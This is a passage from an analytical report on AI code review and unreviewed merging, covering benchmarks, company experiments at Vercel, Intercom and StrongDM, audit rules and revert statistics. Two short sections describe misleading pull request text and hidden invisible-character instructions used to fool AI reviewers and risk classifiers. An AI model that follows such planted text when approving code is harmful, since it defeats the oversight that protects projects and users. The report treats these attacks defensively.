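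Human reviewers are paying less attention elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI repositories from 224 organisations and found that reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines of code, whether or not a change showed traces of AI.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. Slow review is one possible reason for the gap, though testing and decisions about what to release could also delay releases. If review is the bottleneck, the cost of approval, *c*, includes the delay to every other change in the queue. At the company with the doubling target, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge.

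### How a model reviews a change

The simplest AI reviewer receives the diff and instructions in one prompt and returns a list of comments. A more capable one is an agent with a copy of the whole repository. It reads the pull request's title, description and diff, opens related files, searches for other code that depends on the changed lines, and lists its findings, most serious first. The product then posts them as comments on the pull request.

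For the postcode fix, such an agent might search for every use of the saved postcode, find the code that prints courier labels, and see a note there about the middle space. But if only someone in the warehouse knows the courier's rule, the agent can't find it by searching.

Yang and colleagues recorded what ten models did during such reviews. Reading and searching took up 75% of their steps and running code only 8%. The agent opened the file that contained the bug in 95.6% of reviews, commented on that file in 80.2%, and identified the bug in 56.2%. When an agent missed the bug, it had usually opened the right file.

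Depending on the repository's settings, review comments may be only advice, or they may block the merge until the author has dealt with them. A team that accepts agent approvals also has to decide how serious a finding must be to block a merge.

### Why the merge rate is a poor measure of review

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared AIDev pull requests that had received comments but no formal approval or request for changes. Projects merged 45.20% (127 of 281) of those with comments only from automated reviewers, compared with 68.37% (804 of 1,176) of those with comments only from people. The study concludes that review agents can't effectively replace human reviewers.

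The comparison doesn't show this, though it may be true, because people choose which pull requests to read, and many of those that only a bot commented on may have been unwanted. Nachuma and Zibran found that receiving a review was the strongest correlate of merging, and suggest that reviewers put their effort into changes that already look viable. The automated reviewers in this sample also made no formal decisions, and some weren't general reviewers. For example, GitHub's security scanner was involved in 36 of the 98 pull requests that closed without merging.

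Even if reviewers were assigned at random, a higher merge rate wouldn't indicate better review. If 20 of 100 changes are faulty, a reviewer who approves everything has a merge rate of 100%, while one who rejects the faulty changes and approves the rest has a merge rate of 80%.

The complaint that automated reviewers leave too many unimportant comments is more plausible. In 60.2% of the 98 closed cases, no more than 30% of the automated comments raised an important problem, though Chowdhury and colleagues identified such problems partly by searching for keywords. In *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests*, Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) used a model to rate 7,416 bot comments on 4,532 pull requests. The comments scored 8.7 out of 10 for brevity and 6.9 for relevance.

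When bots commented more on a pull request, their comments were less relevant on average and the pull request took longer to merge. Both correlations were weak (about 0.2 in magnitude), and a complicated change would probably attract more comments and take longer anyway. Comment quality was almost unrelated to whether or how fast a pull request merged, which is another reason not to judge reviewers by merge outcomes.

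### Tests with known bugs

A better test is to give the reviewer a change with a known bug, either planted or taken from a project's history, and see whether it finds the bug. Yang and colleagues used real bugs for CRBugBench, a benchmark with 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects. In half the tasks, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the merge, while in the other half the bug was merged and reported later. The agent sees the code as it was at the time and isn't told that there is a bug.

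The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, listed the bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of cases overall, with 79.6% for bugs that people had caught and 64.2% for bugs they had missed. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, scored 47.7%. A review by the Opus 5 agent cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

The best agent's 71.9% can't be meaningfully compared with the human score of 50%, because the researchers fixed the human score when they made half of the tasks out of bugs that reviewers had missed. The combined score for people and the agent, 82.1%, also depends on that choice, since it counts all of the bugs that people caught and the 64.2% of the missed bugs that the agent found. The 64.2% is the most informative result because it shows that a model can find many bugs that human reviewers miss. The agent also missed a fifth of the bugs that people had caught, so replacing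 those reviewers with it would have let some bugs through.

People and agents tended to find different kinds of bugs. Agents did relatively better on severe bugs and reliability problems, and people on maintainability. Agents did worse on large or mixed changes and on bugs that weren't visible in the diff. On 800 further tasks from two large private company repositories, their performance was up to 25.5% lower than on the open-source tasks. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source tasks, but that difference explained just a fifth of the gap. Models may also have seen some of the open-source projects in training, whereas they couldn't have seen the company's private code.

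Other benchmarks are less encouraging. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the best systems caught about a third of the known defects. Two of the three kinds of reviewer it tested couldn't run code or use tools, so they couldn't explore the repository as the agents in CRBugBench did. The third, Google's Gemini Code Assist, made useful comments 78.0% of the time but found 8.1% of the known defects, so a team that judged it by its comments alone would have overrated it. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested models on 2,269 multi-round reviews and found that they more often missed defects that were inconspicuous or depended on what the code meant.

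A team that wants a model to approve merges also needs to know how often it would object to a good change. CRBugBench can't measure this because every task contains a bug. Suppose that 5 of 100 changes are faulty, and a reviewer stops 4 of them but also objects to 19 of the 95 good ones. Only 4 of its 23 objections are then justified, and developers will soon learn to override it.

Adding an AI review does not necessarily improve a human one. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. Yang and colleagues recommend leaving people out of review only for narrow, low-stakes changes, and having an accountable person make the final decision on the rest.

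### When the author and the reviewer share blind spots

A second reviewer is most useful when it catches faults that the first one misses. If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 9%. If they miss exactly the same faults, the second review adds delay and together they still miss 30%.

The same problem arises when one model both writes and reviews a change. The faults that reach review are the ones the model missed while writing, so it may be worse at finding them than at finding other people's. An agent that assumes the courier ignores spaces will probably make the same assumption as a reviewer. CRBugBench can't be used to measure how serious this is, because its changes go back to 2015 and people therefore wrote many of the bugs.

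Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, a blog experiment that was not peer-reviewed, tests self-review directly. Five models wrote code for ten situations that often cause trouble in production and then reviewed their own work, over 3,000 trials. They caught the critical problem 13% of the time. One task was a scheduler for jobs such as sending a daily email. If a firm runs two copies of the program, customers get two emails. Four of the five models never mentioned this in their reviews, but every model explained the problem correctly when asked what would happen with two copies running.

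This result supports the case for AI review. The models could find the faults when prompted differently, and a team can easily give its reviewing agent a list of questions about duplicate copies, heavy traffic and very large tables. But the questions that worked pointed at the fault, so someone had to know what to ask. Without such hints, the gains are much smaller. When Yang and colleagues told agents to report problems more comprehensively, detection rose by 5.8% at most, and Claude Opus 5 barely improved.

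Using several models is the more obvious remedy, and some evidence suggests it could work. In the blog experiment, Codex 5.3 caught a problem with synchronised retries in 63% of its self-reviews, while Opus 4.6 caught it in only 4%. But Opus 4.6 caught another problem in 99% of its self-reviews, the highest rate of any model. However, pooling models helped little on CRBugBench, where researchers compared a single review by GPT-5.6 Sol with three combined reviews by that model and three combined reviews by different models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

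| Reviews combined | Bugs that people caught before merging | Bugs that people missed |
|---|---|---|
| One by GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Three by GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.0% | 53.6% |
| Three by different models | 66.8% | 52.8% |

Reviewing with three different models cost more than three times as much as a single review and did no better than using one model three times. The different models may miss similar problems, or the agent that merged their findings may have discarded some good ones. None of the reviewers had written the changes, so the result doesn't show that a model reviews its own code as well as another model would.

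Tools probably offer more independence than a change of model, because they give the reviewer evidence that doesn't depend on its own judgement. In one CRBugBench task, Claude Opus 5 ran a video downloader's new code on nine archived web pages and found that it worked for only two. Other models missed the fault. Agents could improve a lot here, because they spend so few of their steps running code.

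By the same reasoning, a human reviewer is valuable mainly when she knows something the agent doesn't, such as the courier's rule or what happened the last time someone changed the checkout page. A tired colleague who reads the agent's description, sees that the tests pass and approves the change is not much more independent than a second copy of the model.

### Text that misleads the reviewer

A model reviewing a pull request reads the author's claims about the code as well as the code itself. In a CRBugBench task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a code comment and the pull request's description both explained what a condition was supposed to do. The code did something else, but all the models endorsed it. In another task, Claude Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

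These were honest mistakes, but someone could also write misleading text on purpose, and Yang and colleagues warn that this makes automated review a security risk. False descriptions fool people too, but many projects may use the same reviewing model, so text that misleads it in one project may work in all of them. The danger is greatest where the model's approval is enough to merge a change, and where strangers can submit one, as they can in most open-source projects.

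## How common merging without human review has become

Software teams let programs merge some changes long before coding agents existed. Most software relies on packages that other people wrote and keep updating. A dependency-update bot, such as Dependabot or Renovate, checks for new versions and opens a pull request to update the project. Continuous integration then tests the project with the new version. Many teams add a rule that merges the pull request without human review if the tests pass and the update is minor.

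These dependency updates suit full automation fairly well because they are numerous, similar to one another and usually easy to revert. The diff is often a single line, but the new code is inside the package, and few teams read that code even when a person approves the update. If an attacker gets malicious code into a popular package, bots can spread it to thousands of projects within hours. Renovate can wait several days before accepting a new version, which gives others time to notice the malicious code.

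Even so, *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a 2021 finding that projects merged 37% of bots' pull requests, compared with 73% of people's. Part of the gap probably comes from updates that a newer version replaced before anyone merged them.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Reports about AI and code review often mix up AI-written code, auto-merge, unreviewed merges and agent approvals. Google's widely quoted 75% and Anthropic's figure of more than 80% are shares of code that AI wrote. A firm could have AI write all its code and still have a person review every line, so neither figure measures how much code merged without human review.

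Auto-merge affects only the timing of a merge. The setting still waits for every required review, according to GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request*, so if a project requires human approval, a human has approved each auto-merged change.

Teams can also build their own auto-merger with different rules. Red Hat's tool (2025) requires two approvals by default, but a team can lower that number. Its queue included many dependency updates. When Red Hat described it, the tool would merge a change labelled as failing its tests or missing a review if the change also had a "ready" label and enough approvals.

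A merge is unreviewed if it has no recorded human review, and this can happen with or without auto-merge. The developer of a small project can launch an agent, open its pull request and click "merge" herself. Many companies require someone else to approve first, but an agent's approval meets that requirement without a second person.

An AI-written change can be merged automatically even though a person has reviewed it. For example, an agent might write the shop's postcode fix, a colleague might approve it in the evening, and GitHub might merge it when the tests finish at midnight.

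### Who merged and who reviewed

Three studies of AIDev's popular projects give results that at first seem to conflict. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) traced 29,585 pull requests from opening to outcome and recorded which account merged them. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the account that submitted a change also merged it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) looked for any recorded review by a person or a bot.

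| Source | Share of pull requests | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and Hassan | Merged by an automated account with no recorded review | 0.07% | – |
| Chung and Hassan | Resolved without a recorded review phase (Codex only) | 76.5% | – |
| Yoshioka and colleagues | Merged by the submitter (share of merged pull requests) | 77.5% | 57.6% |
| Duma and colleagues | No recorded review, all repositories | 61.4% | – |
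| Duma and colleagues | No recorded review, repositories with both kinds | 28.9% | 34.5% |

The smallest figure comes from checking which account performed each merge. Chung and Hassan found 54 merges by automated accounts. In 33 of them, a person had reviewed the change first, so the software only carried out a human decision. The other 21, which had no recorded review, make up 0.07% of all the pull requests, or about 0.09% of the merged ones. Even these may have followed a rule that a person set up, such as merging whenever the tests pass, so Chung and Hassan treat 0.07% as an upper limit on how often agents had the authority to merge on their own.

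People's accounts made almost all the other merges, often without a recorded review. The 76.5% amounts to about 16,000 Codex pull requests. The developer who launched the task will have reviewed some of these without leaving a record. The data can also overstate how common review was, because Chung and Hassan count a pull request as entering review when someone requests a review, even if nobody responds. By this measure, 90.3% of Copilot's pull requests entered review.

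The "submitter" counted in the 77.5% was usually a person, because Codex, which wrote most of the sample, opens pull requests through the developer's account. The figure is therefore weak evidence that agents merge their own work, a risk Yoshioka and colleagues warn of. People also merged 57.6% of their own pull requests, and in many teams the author does this after a colleague has approved the change.

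Duma and colleagues come closest to measuring review itself. Bots did most of the reviewing they found, and a person took a visible part in only 16% of the agents' pull requests. Whether a person takes part seems to depend mainly on the project. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, 70% of the agents' pull requests and 69% of the people's had no visible human involvement. But about 26% of human comments on agents' work in these repositories were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on people's work.

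*LGTM! Characteristics of Auto-Merged LLM-based Agentic PRs*, a study presented at the MSR 2026 conference, also suggests that merging without review depends on the project. (LGTM stands for "looks good to me", a common approval comment.) The study apparently uses "auto-merged" to mean merged directly, without review. According to the published record of its data and code (2026), repositories tended to auto-merge either all of their agents' pull requests or none, and more mature repositories more often auto-merged none. The auto-merged changes were smaller and more focused, and maintainers were warier of changes that deleted existing code. Maintainers also auto-merged agents' work more often than people's.

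If each project applies one review policy to all its agents' changes, an average over thousands of projects depends mostly on which projects are in the sample. AIDev is full of Codex's early users, many of whom probably worked alone or in small teams with nobody to ask for a review.

### Newer data

The AIDev data end in mid-2025, and the later evidence is mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined the full pull request histories of repositories from another public dataset. It found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% by early 2026, while the share for people's pull requests stayed at about 14% throughout.

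The 14% for people's pull requests is hard to reconcile with the 69% from Duma and colleagues. The two studies used different repositories, and the 14% covers only merged changes, but most of the gap probably comes from what each study counts as a review. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this problem. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests in their data, only the developer who launched the agent had examined the change, while the comparable share for people's was 21.5%. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if she counts as the author.

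A small sample from mid-2026 gives a higher rate of unreviewed merges. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) covers 230 merged agent pull requests from 7 May to 5 June, in repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least 10 stars. In 44.3% of them, no human other than the author took part in the review. Sampling error alone makes any rate from about 38% to 51% plausible.

The overall figure of 44.3% also depends on the mix of agents, since the share without a human reviewer ranged from 12.5% for Cursor to 66.7% for Claude Code. Amplifying may have sampled 120 pull requests per agent, as its figures for how often each agent changed tests all fit that sample size. If so, a rarely used agent counts as much as a popular one, and 44.3% isn't an estimate for agents' merges as a whole. Whose account each agent uses also explains part of the difference between agents. A developer who gives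 Copilot a task can count as an outside reviewer, while one who launches Claude Code counts as the author. Amplifying infers from a high merge rate and a low review rate that the agent merges its own work, but a developer may have merged it.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* uses a much larger sample, between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests each quarter, though only from public AI repositories. It counts a change as reviewed if a person other than the author formally reviewed it within eight weeks. The review rate was lower for changes with traces of AI use. It was lowest, below 30%, for "fleet operators", the study's term for people who submit very many changes, with or without traces of AI use. When every contributor was given equal weight, the gap between changes with and without traces of AI use disappeared.

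These findings are compatible with the fall that Agarwal and colleagues found. Ordinary projects may have brought agents under their usual review rules while a small number of very productive people merge most of their work without review. The average rate of unreviewed merging across projects would then fall even if the total number of unreviewed changes grew.

The evidence above covers public code, and companies may behave differently. At the company that told its engineers to double their pull requests, about a third of pull requests had no human review by April 2026. Chowdhury and colleagues quote an industry claim that 80% of pull requests get no human comment when AI review is on. But people can approve a change without commenting, so that figure doesn't measure how often code is merged without human review.

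### Vercel's experiment

Vercel, which hosts websites and sells AI tools to developers, has published the most detailed account of a company dropping mandatory review. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) covers one large repository, which holds Vercel's marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow and dashboards and receives over 400 pull requests a week. Every pull request used to need a person's approval, and the average wait was 29 hours. Reviewers approved more than half without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes.

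Vercel built a risk classifier that uses Google's Gemini model to label each pull request high-risk or low-risk, based on its title, description and diff. High-risk changes, which include those to logins, payments, stored data, security and infrastructure, still need a person's approval. Low-risk changes include those to styling, documentation, tests and features that are switched off. The model has to quote lines from the diff and explain its reasoning before it gives the label. Regardless of the model's label, any change to 100 or more files is high-risk, and certain protected files always need a human reviewer. Each assessment costs about five cents.

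Vercel says in its summary that an agent "reviews and merges" these changes, but the approval depends on the risk label. The classifier estimates the damage a mistake could do, *L* in the inequality, and isn't designed to find the mistake. It might reasonably label the shop's postcode fix low-risk because it is a small edit to a form, without detecting the missing space.

Vercel introduced the classifier in three phases. At first the model labelled every change but had no effect on merging, and the company spent about three weeks improving its instructions. The model then began posting its labels and reasons on each pull request, where engineers could mark them as wrong. In the last phase, an agent approved low-risk changes, which could then merge without a human reviewer.

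Before starting, Vercel decided it would stop if the revert rate rose above 5.1% (three times the usual 1.7%), if there were more than 7.2 rollbacks a week, or if the mood in the team was negative. The revert limit was quite loose. The usual 1.7% presumably covered every kind of change, while reviewed low-risk changes had a revert rate of only about 0.4%. If 58% of changes skipped review and everything else stayed the same, the revert rate for those changes could have risen to about 6%, roughly 16 times the rate for reviewed low-risk changes, before the repository as a whole reached the limit. Vercel judged the final result against a stricter threshold of 1%.

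The experiment stayed well within these limits. Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped human review and 2 of the 513 that a person reviewed. The median time to merge was half an hour without human review and 2.3 hours with it. Rollbacks fell from 2.8 to 1.9 a week, and none came from a change that the agent had approved. One rollback involved an incident, caused by a change that the classifier had labelled high-risk and a person had approved.

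### How much the result shows

Zero reverts is weaker evidence than it looks, because low-risk changes seldom need reverting anyway. If unreviewed changes had exactly the same revert rate as the reviewed ones, the chance of seeing none in 671 would be

(1 − 2/513)<sup>671</sup> ≈ 0.07.

A 7% chance is too high to conclude that skipping review made the changes safer. The experiment also can't rule out some harm. Vercel says the data fit a revert rate as high as 0.6% for unreviewed changes, about one and a half times the rate for reviewed changes.

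The changes also weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. The 513 reviewed changes are 43% of all the low-risk ones, the same percentage that Vercel says engineers voluntarily had reviewed. The control group therefore seems to consist of these voluntary reviews. Engineers probably asked for them more often when they were unsure of a change, which would make the reviewed group riskier from the start. Reviewers left no comment in 70% of these reviews, so the experiment partly compared no review with a very light one.

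The headline figure of 58% covers changes by people as well as by agents, so it doesn't measure how much agents do alone. An engineer who writes a change herself has at least read the code, even if the classifier lets it skip review. The 58% also can't be the average for all changes over the experiment, since only 57% of the low-risk ones skipped review (671 of 1,184). It probably describes a later period, after more engineers had got used to the system.

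The classifier marked 93% of changes affecting data integrity and 92% of security changes as high-risk, so it mislabeled about 1 in 13 as low-risk. Some of these may have touched protected files, which would have sent them to a person anyway.

An attacker could try to cause such a mistake, for example by hiding instructions in invisible characters. Vercel removes these characters, never automatically approves changes from newcomers, and gives the model no tools it could misuse. Vercel says a successful attack could at worst get one low-risk change approved, but that understates the risk, because an attacker would want the classifier to label a dangerous change low-risk.

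The strongest part of Vercel's case may be how reviewers used the time they saved. Each had just over 5 pull requests a week to read, down from 13. On large, high-risk changes, the wait for a first review fell from 24.7 hours to 9. Reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%. The classifier's warning on each of these changes may have prompted some of the concerns, which would also be a benefit of the system. The share of high-risk changes that people approved with hardly a look stayed at about 12%.

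### Other companies that let a model approve

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, reports in *AI is approving our pull requests* that agents drive over 93% of pull requests in its two main codebases, but just over 19% merge with an agent approval and no human reviewer.

At Intercom, agents review a change before approving it. Separate agents check whether the description makes sense, whether the diff matches it, and whether the logic is correct and safe. They also check how the change affects other parts of the program. In one test, the system flagged a one-line wording change that contradicted a validation rule elsewhere. It rejects large changes and asks the engineer to split them up. Any engineer can still request a human review, and whoever ships a change has to watch it go live and be ready to roll it back.

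In a pilot of just over 100 pull requests, engineers reverted none. During the first four weeks of wider use, Claude wrote 497 changes that the system reviewed, approved and shipped. These changes are closer to full automation than Vercel's 58%, because a model both wrote and approved them.

Intercom supports its case by comparing revert rates for its backend (server) code, which were 0.53% for AI-written code and 5.39% for human-written code. It presents this as a result for code that its automated system approved, but if agents drive 93% of pull requests and the system approves 19%, the system can have approved at most about a fifth of the agents' work. People presumably reviewed most of the rest. The human-written changes may also be unusually hard ones that engineers didn't want to give to an agent. The pilot adds little evidence, since 100 changes with a revert rate of 0.53% would show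 no reverts 59% of the time.

Other firms have followed. Joey Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, reports that the messaging company Customer.io merged 500 AI-approved pull requests with no production incidents, and that merge time fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. No incidents in 500 changes is compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 170. At Ona, which sells coding agents, Benjamin Stark asks whether an agent whose review comments people accept 88% of the time could approve some changes outright. The acceptance rate shows that the comments are usually sensible, but it doesn't measure how many faults the agent misses. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* credits two earlier companies with the approach and repeats Intercom's revert rates, so there is less independent evidence than the number of firms adopting the approach suggests.

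Stripe, the payments company, is sometimes wrongly counted among the companies that merge code without human review. *Stripe Deploys 1,000+ Weekly AI-Generated Pull Requests With Minions* (2026) opens by claiming that Stripe's agents "autonomously generate and merge" over 1,000 pull requests a week, though its key points add that people review them all. According to Stripe's *Minions*, the agents work unattended and write all the code, but an engineer looks at the result, opens the pull request and asks another engineer to review it. Stripe's second post says the number has since passed 1,300 a week, still with human review, and InfoQ (2026) quotes a Stripe engineering manager who confirms this. Stripe has therefore automated the writing of these changes but not their approval, in code that handles over $1 trillion in payments a year.

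### A team that bans human review

StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to servers and databases, has gone much further. In early 2026 its AI team, which began with three people, described a "software factory" whose rules forbid people from writing or reviewing code. People describe what the software should do, and agents write and test it until it works.

The team replaced review with tests based on scenarios that describe what a user wants to achieve. It keeps the scenarios outside the codebase so that the coding agents can't tailor their code to them. Because an outcome can be partly right, a model judges how well the software satisfies each scenario. The team also had agents build imitations of outside services such as Slack and Okta (a login service), so that it could run thousands of scenarios without touching a real account.

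Hidden scenarios are harder than ordinary tests to pass without doing the task, and mistakes made against the imitation services do little harm. But if the imitation courier accepts a postcode without a space and the real one doesn't, every scenario will pass and the labels will still fail. The people who write the scenarios also have to think of what could go wrong, which is much of what a knowledgeable reviewer contributes.

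StrongDM shows that a skilled team with a large budget for running models can merge code without human review. There was no control group, so the case doesn't show how often unreviewed software fails compared with reviewed software. It is also atypical because the team started with new code, whereas most companies have to change old systems whose requirements nobody has fully written down.

### What auditors require

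Companies often keep mandatory review because they believe their auditors demand it. Vercel argues that compliance frameworks require a well-defined process for managing changes, but not specifically manual peer review. This is broadly right for SOC 2, the audit many software companies use to reassure customers about security. Its criterion on changes requires a company to authorise, document, test and approve them, but doesn't specify that a colleague has to read the code.

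A SOC 2 auditor checks whether a company follows the controls it has described. If those controls require a second engineer to approve every change, each merge without that approval violates them, so the company has to rewrite the control before it changes the practice. Intercom consulted its auditor, Schellman, before expanding its automated approval system, and reports that the process meets the requirements of SOC 2 and several other frameworks. Every automated approval leaves a record of the comments, test results and decision.

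Other standards are more specific. ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, includes a control that separates conflicting duties, so that one person can't both make a sensitive change and approve it. A firm whose agent writes and approves the same change would have to explain how it meets this control. PCI DSS, the standard for companies that handle card data, requires a review of custom software before release but allows automated methods. A manual reviewer must be someone other than the code's author. The standard also requires authorised parties to approve changes to live systems, and it is debatable whether a model can be an authorised party. Vercel avoids that question in most cases because its classifier sends payment changes to a person.

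Vercel also argues that its audit trail has improved, because 52% of human approvals used to come with no explanation and every change now has a written risk assessment. The software blogger Voss points out that the record of a merged change looks the same whether someone thought about it or a rule let it through. A written assessment is more informative than an unexplained approval, but it records the model's basis for rating the change harmless. Finding one for every change lets an auditor confirm only that the company followed its process.

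## What production failures and revert rates show about agent changes

Companies that let changes merge without human review mostly report few or no reverts, while surveys and news reports link AI-written code to outages. Both can be accurate, because people arguing about failures tend to treat several different questions as one.

### Three questions about failure

Agents' changes may fail more often than people's, and unreviewed changes may fail more often than reviewed ones, whoever wrote them. Even if neither is true, failures can increase because a team is making more changes.

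If 1% of changes fail, a team that merges 100 a week will average one failure a week. With agents, it might merge 200 and have two. Even if the failure rate fell to 0.7%, 200 changes would cause an average of 1.4 failures a week, so customers would see more faults although each change was less likely to fail.

Approval is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, and every term in that inequality applies to a single change. Doubling the number of changes therefore doubles both the cost of review and the damage that review prevents, so higher volume doesn't by itself strengthen the case for reviewing each change. Volume matters only if it changes one of the terms, for example if staff have so many failures to repair that each one lasts longer.

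There is little direct evidence on whether skipping review causes failures, because neither Vercel nor the company that told its engineers to double their pull requests randomly chose which changes to review.

A randomized trial would have to be large. If review cut the failure rate from 1.5% to 1%, a team would need about 7,700 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A repository with 400 pull requests a week, like Vercel's, would take about nine months to fill both groups.

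### How often projects revert agents' changes

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, examined whether agents' changes fail more often than people's. The study followed agents' merged pull requests from AIDev's popular projects for 90 days and compared them with a sample of people's pull requests from some of the same projects.

| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverted within 90 days |
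|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | about 3,000 | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people. Taken together, the five agents had a revert rate of about 7.7%, compared with 11.5% for people, but that lower rate depends on Codex, which supplied 76% of the agents' pull requests. The other four agents had a combined rate of about 13%, slightly higher than the rate for people.

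All these rates are far above the usual 1.7% at Vercel, probably in part because of how Kraishan detected reverts. For each pull request, Kraishan took the file with the most changes, listed the commits that touched it over the next 90 days, and flagged any whose message was worded like a revert. The procedure, as described, doesn't confirm that the revert undid that pull request.

This could inflate the rates a lot. Suppose an online shop reverts 1% of its changes, and its programmers edit the checkout file 12 more times in the 90 days after an agent's fix. The chance that they revert at least one of those 12 edits is about 11%, and any such revert would count against the agent's fix even if that fix worked. Kraishan acknowledges that the method also misses faults that a programmer corrects without using the word "revert".

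Errors like these could distort the comparison because they may not affect every group equally. Agents and people may work on different files, and files that change often are flagged more. A developer working alone with Codex may also respond to a fault by asking for another change instead of reverting the first.

Teams chose which agent to use and which tasks to give it, so a low revert rate may partly reflect easy tasks. The projects also differed. All the human pull requests came from 810 repositories where agents also worked, but only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from those repositories. The revert comparison includes 17,756 pull requests from Codex, so at least 8,000 of them came from other projects, where Kraishan had no human pull requests to compare them with.

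In the same data, projects reverted Copilot's pull requests twice as often as Codex's, even though 51.2% of Copilot's had a review record and only 5.4% of Codex's did. Projects with active reviewers may give agents different work and notice faults sooner, which is a more likely explanation than review making code worse. A project where nobody checks the code will have few reverts even if the code is bad.

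### How long agents' code lasts

Another way to judge merged code is to see how long it goes unchanged. GitClear, a company that analyses code, reported that programmers were reverting or updating a growing share of new lines within two weeks as AI assistants spread. This raised the worry that code written by agents doesn't last.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 AIDev projects until someone changed or deleted each line, or until the end of 2025. Its main result was a hazard ratio of 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). At any given time after merging, a line that nobody had yet touched was about 17% less likely to be changed or deleted if it came from an agent's pull request.

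The ratio was 0.76 for agents that a developer starts and supervises, mostly Copilot and Codex. It was 0.95 for Devin, which its maker markets as a more autonomous engineer, and that is too close to 1 to establish a difference.

These figures give every pull request equal weight. When Rahman and colleagues weighted every line equally instead, the differences were no longer significant. They explain why with a hypothetical project that has 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add 10 lines each, which nobody touches. The reformatting changes 91% of the added lines, but code from only 1% of the pull requests.

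A line of code may survive because it works, but also because nobody uses that part of the program or nobody has noticed the fault. Code is also changed for reasons other than repair. Only about a third of the commits that modified the code were bug fixes (35.6% for agents' code and 32.5% for people's), and many of the others added features or made improvements.

In November, the same researchers re-examined the question in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026). They ran 88 analyses that combined nine choices such studies involve, including how to follow a line that moves, whether a change of formatting counts, and whether to compare code only within the same project. For supervised agents, the choices affected the size of the difference but almost never its direction, whereas for Devin they determined the direction.

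The result for Devin depended most on how the analysis calculated uncertainty. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's code changed sooner than people's when they treated each line as independent evidence. But lines in the same project can change together, as when one commit reformats 10,000 of them. When the analyses allowed for this, only 3 found that Devin's code changed sooner, no more than the researchers got by randomly shuffling the labels for who wrote the code. Comparisons within projects found no difference.

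Devin's revert rate of 14.5% deserves similar caution, because Kraishan's paper describes no such allowance. If a few projects reverted much of Devin's work for reasons specific to those projects, the difference between Devin's rate and the human rate could be much less certain than it looks.

Kraishan's measure of later work on a file also depends heavily on the length of the original change, because he divided the number of follow-up commits by that length. The median was 0.5 commits per 100 changed lines for Claude Code and 5.3 for people. Claude Code's median pull request was about 9.5 times as long (495 lines compared with 52), which would produce most of this gap even if both needed the same number of follow-up commits.

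In *Will It Survive?*, a keyword search for "auth" also matched "Co-authored-by", a label that credits a second author, which made it look as if people modified agents' code for different reasons. When Rahman and colleagues reran the designs of five published studies on their own data, a single choice changed the result of each one. The safest reading is that code from supervised agents lasted at least as long as people's code in these projects, and that nobody has shown that Devin's code lasted a shorter time. Both findings concern agents from the first half of 2025.

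### DORA's findings on stability

Reverts and survival times describe single changes, while DORA, a research group at Google, surveys software professionals about how well their teams deliver software. DORA's *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) distinguishes throughput, the volume and speed of releases, from instability, a measure of reliability and of how often changes succeed. One of DORA's standard metrics is the change failure rate, the share of deployments that cause a fault needing urgent repair.

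DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that AI use was associated with higher throughput, reversing the previous year's result, but still with more instability. The report's claim that AI "increases" instability is stronger than a survey can establish. In a more precise passage quoted by the analyst firm RedMonk (2025), DORA expects that, of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the heavier AI user will report more instability. This finding relies on self-reports, and some unmeasured difference may explain it. For example, teams under pressure to release quickly might both adopt AI sooner and break things more often.

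Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to the volume of changes, which it says destabilises teams that lack strong automated tests, mature version control and fast feedback. But volume alone would raise the number of failures, not the share of changes that fail. That share could rise if the extra code overwhelms a team's deployment system and its reviewers, which InfoQ (2026) says can happen in its account of DORA's later report. Teams with fast feedback and loosely connected systems did gain from AI, which gives some support to the classic conditions.

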